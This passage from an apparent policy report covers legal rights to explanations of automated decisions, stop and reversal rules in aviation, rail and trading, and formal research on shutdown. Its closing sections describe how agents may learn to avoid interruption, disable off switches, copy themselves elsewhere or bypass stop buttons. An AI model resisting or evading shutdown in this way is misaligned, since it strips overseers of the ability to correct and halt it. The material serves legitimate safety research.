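Dun & Bradstreet also argued that trade secrecy entitled it to say no more. Austrian law supported the firm, because it generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that relies on a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the explanation would reveal other people's data. The result cannot be that the person receives no information.

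This is a sensible compromise, since a person seldom needs a whole scoring model to contest one decision. But the applicant then depends on an authority with the time and expertise to examine the secret material. The secret could also belong to the bank's model provider. The bank would still have to explain the decision, so it would need to obtain information that it may have no contractual right to see.

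Evans and colleagues conclude that the law does not require companies to use only models that people can fully interpret. But a company cannot comply if it cannot say how it reached a decision, or if it has only the vendor's assurance that the product performs well. They describe a hospital triage model that rated asthma patients as low-risk for pneumonia. In the data, these patients had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Researchers found the error because they could read the model's rules. A hospital with an opaque system might have given a wrong explanation of its decisions in good faith.

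### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, a lender that refuses an application must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. The duty applies whether an employee, a formula or an agent made the decision, so the applicant does not have to show that the process was solely automated.

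The American duty is also narrower than the European one because it covers the reasons for the result but not the procedure that led to it. "Too much existing debt" might satisfy the American rule even if the applicant never learned that an agent had counted the same debt twice, though she would at least know to check her debt figures.

California has rules closer to the GDPR. From January 2027, businesses that let technology replace human judgement in significant decisions must notify people beforehand and explain the logic on request. These rules will often not apply to bank loans, because the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law.

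### Documents and incident reports for regulators

Regulators receive the most detailed information, but mostly when they ask for it. The provider of a high-risk system must keep the system's technical documentation available for ten years. If an authority makes a reasoned request, the provider must hand over whatever the authority needs to check compliance, including any logs the provider controls. The authority must keep this information confidential, so the documents do not automatically reach a person who is contesting a decision.

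Before banks first use an AI system to evaluate creditworthiness, they will also have to assess its likely effects on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who could be harmed and how people can complain, and banks must send the results to the regulator. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

The AI Act sets separate reporting duties for serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count, so a lending agent that systematically refused applicants because of their ethnic origin could cause a reportable incident. The deployer must notify the provider first and then the regulator, but only once it has identified the incident, and a pattern of unjustified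 refusals is much easier to miss than a physical accident.

The American reporting laws, in California and New York, are aimed at catastrophic risks, so developers would not have to report a wrongly refused loan under either. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

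### Checks before sale, fines and investigations

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the AI Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including credit scoring, the provider does this without an outside body. The result therefore depends heavily on how the provider interprets vague requirements such as an "appropriate" level of traceability.

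Technical standards should narrow that freedom, but the relevant one is missing. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has recognised the first standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The presumption of compliance it provides does not cover logs, instructions or human oversight. A provider could therefore have excellent quality management and still keep logs with too little detail to explain a refusal.

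Fines give companies a stronger reason to be careful. Under the GDPR, they can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and the largest so far was €1.2 billion. For breaches of the duties discussed here, the AI Act sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% of turnover. According to Evans and colleagues, several countries can fine a company for the same breach of the AI Act, whereas the GDPR generally gives cross-border cases to one lead authority. However, a regulator must establish a breach before it can impose a fine, and the fine does not give the applicant an explanation or a loan.

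Regulators depend heavily on companies' records to establish a breach. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for an investigation, including trade secrets, but they cannot obtain logs that were never kept. Responsibility for enforcement is also divided among agencies. The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that in Germany the Federal Network Agency handles complaints under the AI Act, while the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in regulated financial services. Complaints under the GDPR go to a data protection authority. A single refused loan could therefore involve three agencies, each with part of the evidence.

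The Commission has a similar problem with the largest AI companies. According to Uuk, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. That seems right, because a company that has misunderstood its own incident can mislead the regulator even if it answers every question honestly.

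Independent audits could supply some of the missing verification. Perez recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez wants evaluators and regulators to have an enforceable right of access to evidence, because a company can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. Even a good audit of a model would reveal little about one bank's lending decisions, because these also depend on the agent program, the bank's instructions and the applicant's data. A court-appointed expert, like the one in CK's case, is better placed to examine a single decision.

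### Claims by individuals and groups

People can sue for compensation under the GDPR, and Evans and colleagues report that they already do. Non-profit organisations can bring group claims in the EU, which is useful when each person has lost too little to justify an individual lawsuit. The AI Act gives individuals no right to compensation, but qualified non-profits can seek a court order to end a breach.

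GDPR rights may soon become narrower. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on a set of amendments. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) says that organisations could treat a request for personal data as excessive if they can show an abusive intention, as when someone sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm. This should not affect a person who asks once why a bank refused her.

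A proposed rule on data stored under a code instead of a name is more worrying. Lewis Silkin reports that the Council would keep the definition of personal data but clarify that coded data may be personal for one organisation and not for another that cannot identify anyone from it. Critics quoted in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) say this narrows the definition. A company that received coded bank records and returned a score might then argue that it held no personal data and owed no explanation. That could partly reopen the gap that the SCHUFA ruling closed. The proposal is not law, and the European Parliament had not adopted a position when The Paypers reported on it in late October.

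### Evidence in product liability cases

Suing over a faulty agent is difficult because the manufacturer has most of the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses this problem for software and AI systems, which it expressly treats as products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to change their national laws, and the directive applies only to products placed on the market after that date. Claimants will rely on those national laws, so they may be unable to use the new rules in a country that misses the deadline.

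Suppose an agent that organises a family's files permanently deletes the family's photographs. The family must first present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an understandable form, so ten thousand pages of raw logs might not be enough.

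If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must do the same if the family shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the loss. In a technically complex case, the court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the damage, if the family shows that it is likely but would still face excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

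These rules would often spare claimants from having to prove what happened inside a model. They also give manufacturers a reason to keep good logs, because a company without them will struggle to rebut a presumption. But the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, not purely financial loss or discrimination alone. It therefore offers almost nothing to someone wrongly refused credit by an agent.

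### A refused loan

Suppose a woman in Germany applies online for an €8,000 car loan in early 2027. The bank's AI agent reads her bank statements, gets her credit score from an agency and calculates what she can afford. Two minutes later, it emails her a refusal. She earns €2,600 a month and has regular bills of €1,900, which leaves €700, above the bank's minimum of €400. But the agent has mistaken a one-off payment of €900 for a monthly bill, so it calculates that she is €200 short every month.

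The applicant's first obstacle is finding out that an agent made the decision. The GDPR requires the bank to tell her about automated decisions when it collects her data, but the bank may claim that its decisions are human because an employee approves them in batches. An employee who approves 300 refusals in an hour spends an average of twelve seconds on each. That is very unlikely to count as meaningful involvement, but the applicant cannot see how the employee works. She may have to complain to the data protection authority just to establish that she has a right to an explanation.

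Suppose the bank accepts that the decision was automated. It normally has a month to answer her request. It might blame the credit agency, which would send her to the wrong company, since her score was fine. Or it might reply that she did not meet its "internal affordability criteria". After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, that reply would not be enough. The bank should tell her that it requires applicants to have €400 a month to spare, that the agent calculated a shortfall of €200, and which payments the agent counted. She would then quickly spot the mistake.

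The bank can give that answer only if it kept the calculation. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply yet, and may never apply to this agent if the bank doesn't significantly change the agent. If the bank kept only the refusal email, it could run the application again, but the agent might read the statements correctly the second time. That would give the applicant good evidence that something went wrong, but wouldn't show what it was.

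If the bank calls its criteria a trade secret, it must show them to the data protection authority or a court. The authority can order an explanation, but a company may not provide one even after the order is final. In CK's case, an Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, then decided that the firm had done enough, although it had supplied nothing new. CK had to sue again, and when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025, her case still had to go back to the court in Vienna.

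If the explanation arrives, the applicant can have the false monthly bill corrected and ask for a person to review the decision. The bank may still refuse her for another lawful reason, because the GDPR gives her a right to contest the decision but not a right to a loan. By then, she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. She can claim the extra interest from the bank if she proves that a breach of the GDPR caused it, but she needs the same record of the agent's calculation to prove this.

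## How law has stopped machines and reversed automated transactions

Aviation regulators, railways and stock exchanges have dealt with questions that the AI laws leave open, such as who may restart a halted machine and what condition its operators must leave it in. Some of their rules would suit AI agents with little change, but others work only because one organisation controls the whole system.

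### Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, an automated flight-control system had responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required only new instructions for pilots. It grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Perez notes that it was the last of the main aviation regulators to do so, two days after China's.

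The FAA issued its emergency order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), before it knew the cause, relying on wreckage and satellite data that pointed to "the possibility of a shared cause". The FAA needed neither a proven breach nor Boeing's agreement, but most of the AI stopping rules require one or the other.

The order also let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, but they could not take off again. Airlines could get permits to fly them without passengers for storage, repair or testing. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its operating certificate. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

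The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the investigations identified seven safety issues. Boeing then submitted new software that used two flight computers at once. The FAA tested how this software handled failures, audited how Boeing developed it and flew the modified aircraft. Crews from four airlines took part in workload tests, and experts with no role in the original certification reviewed Boeing's changes.

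The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020. Before returning to service, each existing American 737 MAX needed new software, rerouted wiring, a sensor test and a trial flight, among other things (FAA 2020). Pilots also needed new training. Perez describes the sequence as detection, halt, investigation, fix, validation and conditional return, and finds nothing like it in AI governance. He adds that the return depended on proof that Boeing had removed the danger, not on finishing the accident investigations, and Ethiopia's was still open.

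A shop could follow a small version of this sequence with its refund agent. Before restarting the agent, someone other than the person who fixed it could run it on a few hundred past orders, with payments switched off, and check that it refunds £20 for a £20 item. Regulators would find the method harder to apply to agents in general. One approved fix served the whole 737 MAX fleet because every plane had nearly the same design. Two agents built on the same model may have different instructions and tools, so a fix that works for one shop may do nothing for another.

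Regulators can also require a fix without stopping the machine. Perez gives the example of two million Teslas that the US road safety regulator recalled in 2023 over their Autosteer feature. The "recall" was a software update sent over the internet, and every car stayed on the road. Most faults in agents will probably be repaired this way. That is reasonable when a fault can be tolerated for a few days, but it would have been a poor response to an agent losing £600 a minute.

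A halt can also be too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blowout in 2010, the US government ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, which an appeals court held was not contempt. By then rigs were leaving the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An order to withdraw an AI model is open to the same objection, since it halts harmless agents along with dangerous ones.

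### Lac-Mégantic and the safe state

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* explains that the engineer set hand brakes on the five locomotives and two other cars. One locomotive stayed running to supply the air brakes. Railway rules required hand brakes that could hold the train alone and a test to confirm that they could. But the engineer left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, which made the hand brakes seem sufficient when they were not.

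That night the running locomotive caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* found that this followed railway instructions. With no engine running, air slowly leaked from the brakes. The board estimated that the train began to roll about 59 minutes after the last people left. It ran 7.2 miles downhill and derailed in the town centre, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

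The train had been stationary for two hours, so a check would have shown that it had stopped. But it stayed in place only while an engine kept running, and the firefighters had a good reason to turn that engine off. In response, Canada's transport ministry required railways to keep unauthorised people out of the cabs of unattended locomotives and to remove the levers that set the locomotives' direction. It also barred railways from leaving a locomotive unattended on a main track if it was coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods.

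An agent can have the same weakness. Suppose the refund agent temporarily blocks suspicious orders and must renew each block every ten minutes. If someone halts the agent, the blocks expire and the warehouse ships the goods. To discover this in advance, the shop would have to test with the agent completely off, just as the engineer needed to test the hand brakes with the air brakes released.

The better design is a block that stays in place until somebody removes it. Chemical plants commonly use this design. According to Perez, their automatic shutdown systems are often built so that losing power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state.

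### Kill functions and circuit breakers

Automated trading is the closest established parallel to a fast AI agent, because programs send orders to exchanges without a person approving each one. In the EU, the main rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Article 12 requires a trading firm to have a "kill functionality", which lets it immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, trading desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it stop one faulty program without stopping everything.

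In *Kill functionality* (2017), the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one button connected to all its systems, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. In the trading software described in CQG's manual *Emergency Controls*, for example, a user can cancel orders by trader, account, product or algorithm, and has to confirm the request before it takes effect.

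Other articles supply much of what the AI Act's stop-button provision lacks:

- Article 2 requires compliance staff to be in contact at all times with the people who can use the kill function.
- Article 14 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind. They must test these arrangements every year.
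- Article 15 requires a trading system to switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions. It stays off until a designated employee re-enables it.
- Article 16 requires alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The trader in charge must monitor the algorithm, and so must a risk team that does not report to that trader.

A firm's own controls may fail along with its trading system, so exchanges must have a kill function too. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), an exchange must be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request if the member is technically unable to cancel them. A payment service could offer shops the same help when they cannot stop an agent.

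A kill function can cancel only unexecuted orders. Once a trade has gone through, the firm owns shares that it may have to sell at a loss. Similarly, the shop could cancel refunds that were still queued, but it would have to recover those already paid from customers.

American law relies more on preventing bad orders. The market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automated controls to reject orders that appear erroneous or exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The rule does not expressly require a kill function.

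Circuit breakers halt trading in response to prices, so nobody has to first identify the program at fault. For most of the trading day, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 share index pauses all US stock trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% triggers another pause, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Individual stocks have their own price bands and five-minute pauses.

A similar rule would have suited the shop. If returned items cost about £20 each, the agent normally refunds £600 a minute, and the fault doubled that. An automatic pause at one and a half times the usual rate could have caught the fault within a few minutes, although it might also have stopped legitimate refunds on the first Monday after Christmas.

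### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The American rule was already in force when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to install new software on one of eight servers. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old trading function, which was still on that server. The old function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

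Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no written procedures for responding to such an incident. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the old function started running on those too. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the market access rule.

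Knight's failed repair is the best argument for a kill function that staff can use before they understand the fault. Its staff were diagnosing a live system while the firm lost $10 million a minute, and their first attempted fix made things worse. The shop would have faced the same pressure on a smaller scale, with three plausible causes and no time to tell them apart.

### Cancelling trades that have gone through

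US exchanges can cancel a "clearly erroneous" trade, which their rules define mainly by how far its price was from a reference price. A firm normally has 30 minutes to request a cancellation. After Knight's failure, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%. Knight had to bear its losses on the rest. Everyone knew the trades were a mistake, but the other parties had dealt at believable prices and might already have sold the shares on.

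Fixing the price threshold for cancelling trades in advance makes cancellation more predictable. In the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from earlier levels, a threshold they chose afterwards. A trader who had bought at a 55% discount kept the shares, while one who had bought at a 65% discount lost them, though neither could have known the threshold when trading. The SEC approved clearer thresholds later that year.

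The Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020) concerned an exchange that reversed trades without a clear right to do so. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, Quoine made a mistake while changing passwords, which cut off its supply of outside market prices. With few orders left on the exchange, Quoine's software closed out two other customers' positions at a fallback price in B2C2's program, about 250 times the market rate in B2C2's favour. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades on its own authority.

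B2C2 sued and won. Quoine's terms said that a completed order was irreversible. A separate risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at aberrant prices, but the trial court held that the statement was not part of the contract. Quoine also argued that the trades were void because of a mistake that B2C2 must have known about. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal assessed B2C2's knowledge by what the programmer who wrote its software knew. He had set the fallback price as a precaution, without expecting anyone to trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood.

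One judge, Lord Mance, disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades, and would have allowed Quoine to reverse them. His test seems better for AI agents. B2C2's program always gave the same response to the same inputs, so it made some sense to look at what its author had in mind. Nobody writes down in advance how an AI agent will respond to each situation, so its builder may have had no view about the transaction in dispute.

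A practical lesson from the majority's decision is that a company using agents should put any power to reverse transactions in its contract before anything goes wrong. The shop, for instance, might reserve the right to reclaim an overpaid refund within 14 days, and would be wise to specify how large the error must be.

### Mistakes made with an electronic agent

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, lets a person cancel a transaction if she made a mistake while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a program that acts without human review. The right applies only if the program gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything she received, and not have used or benefited from it. A company cannot remove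 this right in its terms and conditions.

Suppose a customer types 11 instead of 1 when ordering a kettle, and the seller's program takes the order immediately. She can send the kettles back unused and owe nothing. If the program had first shown her that she was ordering 11 kettles and asked her to confirm, she would normally not have this right. The section therefore gives sellers a reason to add a confirmation step, which is cheaper for everyone than reversing the order.

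The rule protects people only from mistakes they make themselves. If a customer asks her AI agent for one kettle and it orders 11, it is hard to call the error hers. Under another part of the Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms, so she would probably have to rely on the general law of mistake, as Quoine did. The shop cannot use section 10 to recover its overpaid refunds either, because its own agent made the mistake.

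In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) list erroneous purchases among the old problems of long-distance commerce that AI agents revive. They mention a business owner who honoured the wrong prices that the owner's AI tools had quoted to customers. They propose that agents explain themselves before acting as well as afterwards, so that users can prevent mistakes. This would extend the idea behind the confirmation page to a person's own agent.

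### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy AI systems, not just halt them. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. In 2021, the FTC ordered Everalbum to delete those photos and any models or algorithms developed using its customers' face data. In 2023, it issued a similar order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves.

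These orders are difficult to verify. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. A company that lies in such a statement risks prosecution, but the statement does not show the FTC what is on the company's servers. An inspector can confirm that a particular file is gone, but cannot prove that no copy exists elsewhere. Without records of which data went into which model, a company may not know what it has to delete. Rite Aid had to tell outside companies to delete the images and anything they had developed from them, so compliance depended partly on firms it did not control.

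Deleting a model also doesn't undo its past effects, and it did not help the shoppers whom Rite Aid's staff had already followed or accused. It may not stop an AI agent for long either, because the agent program, its stored memory and its access to the shop's payment account would all remain, and someone could connect them to a different model the same afternoon. Cancelling the agent's access to the payment account would be quicker and much easier to check.

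### One exchange, many systems

An exchange can cancel a trade because it runs the market and keeps the record of every trade. Its members accepted its rules when they joined, so it can correct both sides of a trade at once. The refund agent's actions cannot be reversed this way because no single company controls the order record, the payment and the email.

Stopping the agent also involves several companies, but ESMA's approach of using one decision to trigger several switches would still help. The shop could authorize one employee to suspend the agent's accounts with the payment and email services, and write down the sequence for suspending them. If every payment carried an identifier for the agent, as every order on a European exchange is traceable to an algorithm, the payment service could block only that agent.

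The person who first sees a problem may not be the one who can stop the machine. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. The same arrangement would cost the shop almost nothing.

Old railway rules suggest a way to stop parts of an agent that nobody is watching. Perez found that in 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway told drivers to stop when they ran over a warning detonator on the track, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Similarly, a payment service could refuse an agent's requests unless the shop had confirmed within the last minute that the agent was allowed to run. This would also stop a forgotten copy of the agent. The Lac-Mégantic accident shows why the shop would first need to check what happens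 to unfinished work when the confirmations stop.

All these rules were written for machines that did not act to prevent being stopped. A train's brakes only have to overcome its momentum, but Perez warns that a sufficiently capable agent could understand the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it.

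## Formal results on agents that accept interruption

An AI agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Similarly, if a shop tells its refund agent to process all of the day's requests, the agent can't finish them after someone switches it off, so staying on helps it achieve its goal.

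This reason affects behaviour only if the agent acts as if it knows that people could shut it down, and can influence whether they do. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero as an example that meets neither condition. An agent with internet access might meet both, since it could copy itself to another server. Thornley uses "wants" and "prefers" as shorthand for how an agent acts, and the rest of this section does the same.

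An agent can also have reasons to accept shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that one of its goals could be to respect people's wishes, and that this goal could outweigh the others. Some researchers have tried to show mathematically that most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown. One model, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that training is equally likely to produce any set of goals that would have performed perfectly in training. Thorstad replies that lessons from training carry over to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal one kind of snake will probably not steal other kinds. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to a similar argument on the grounds that facts about most variants of an agent's goals reveal little about how that agent will behave.

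The results below are more useful to engineers, because they identify conditions that a designer could try to meet or break.

### Learning from interruptions

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour the actions that earn more. Interruptions can distort this process. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners care more about the boxes outside. By the same process, a robot that could reach its off switch might learn to disable it.

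Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary override that makes the agent follow a different policy (a rule for choosing actions). They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite these overrides, its own policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy for a world with no further interruptions.

Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table with an estimated value for each action in each situation. After each action, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus a discounted value for what comes next:

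- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it.
- Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if a person forced it.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and standard Sarsa is not. For example, suppose each reward counts half as much as the one a step earlier. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8 in total, or move to a place where it earns 1 at every step, worth 2. But in the better place, someone interrupts the agent at least half the time, and it then earns nothing. Sarsa includes the interruptions in its estimate for moving, which falls below 1.75, so the agent learns to stay away. Q-learning leaves them out, and its estimate is still 2. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the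 person imposed.

The proof assumes a finite environment in which the agent can reach every situation and keeps trying every action. It also assumes that the designer has specified the right rewards. The guarantee applies only in the long run. At first the agent must ignore some presses of the button so that it can explore enough, and the probability that it obeys a press rises towards certainty over time. Ignored presses might be tolerable in a simulator, but no shop should accept them from an agent that makes payments.

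Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

For today's agents, the result matters mainly during training, because a model with fixed parameters does not learn in this way from a shop's interruptions. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) lists these among methods that are not safely interruptible without modification, and Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all such methods can be easily repaired.

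They also leave open how an agent should prepare for scheduled interruptions, which matters for the refund agent. If it knows that someone will switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, it should first finish or cancel the refunds in progress. An agent that learns to act as if no interruption will ever come has no reason to do this.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) look for an agent with a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their agent tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the agent off.

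Suppose the refund agent is considering a disputed claim. Paying is worth +10 to the shop if the claim is genuine and −20 if it is fraudulent, and the agent puts the probability that it is genuine at 0.6. Paying immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent defers to an employee who can always tell whether a claim is genuine, the shop gains 10 from genuine claims and loses nothing on fraudulent ones. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, which makes it the agent's best option.

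Now let the employee make the wrong choice one time in five, and raise the probability of a genuine claim to 0.95. Paying immediately is worth 8.5. Deferring brings in 0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6 from genuine claims that the employee allows, and loses 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2 on fraudulent ones that slip through, which leaves 7.4. The agent now prefers not to defer. Neither change would have been enough alone:

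| Option | 60% sure, faultless employee | 60% sure, employee errs 1 in 5 | 95% sure, faultless employee | 95% sure, employee errs 1 in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | −2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 6 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

If an employee errs one time in five, the agent stops deferring to them once it is more than about 89% sure. If it is 95% sure, it defers only to someone who errs less than about one time in ten. An employee with two seconds to review each refund would probably err more often than that.

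Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for the agent than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks its proposed action could be good or bad. The agent can infer that the action was bad if the person switches it off, but not if the power fails.

They also give a formula for people who make mistakes. If the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

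Δ = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's true value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the agent's best guess. The agent defers when Δ is positive, so uncertainty in its estimate favours deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think an agent should sometimes refuse to defer. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

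A designer cannot solve the problem by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies. In simulations, such an agent deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

The game also lasts for only one decision, and waiting for an answer has no downside. The person's choice is the agent's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies a version in which the person and the agent each know things the other does not. Even under ideal assumptions, giving either of them more information can increase or decrease how often the agent defers. A better dashboard for the employee would therefore not necessarily make the agent more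 likely to wait.

### An agent with a faulty goal

The most damaging objection concerns programming errors. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the agent's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. One action is worth either +2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, but an agent with the error calculates these values as +2 or +54. A shutdown order may help the faulty agent work out which case it faces, but it carries on either way because it values the action above stopping in both cases.

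The fault and the harmful case coincide 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. The agent can gain at most 2, so the person expects to lose overall whatever orders they give. The theorem about deferring does not apply, because it assumes the agent correctly interprets the person's choices, and this agent does not.

Carey then hard-codes the agent to obey a shutdown order regardless of its calculations. The person can now tell the agent to take a safe action worth 1 and then to shut down. A faulty agent ignores the first order but obeys the second, and the average result is +0.9. This protection fails if the agent can bypass the point where the button works. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a large enough reward makes a healthy agent shut down too. Carey also tries setting the shutdown reward to exactly what the agent would have expected to receive by carrying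 on. That works if bypassing the button slightly reduces the agent's reward, but fails if bypassing it increases the reward even slightly.

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that such errors are a real problem but points out that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider framework behind the off-switch game. But people need a stop button most when something else has already gone wrong, so it should depend on as few other parts as possible. Carey would prefer a guarantee that relied only on one small, verified piece of code. An agent that defers because it is uncertain will also stop deferring to fallible people once it becomes sure, even if it is wrong.

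### Thornley's theorems

Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

The first result is that an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The proof assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and that its preferences are consistent in several ways. It also assumes that the agent gives up nothing by tampering and cares about tampering only for its consequences.

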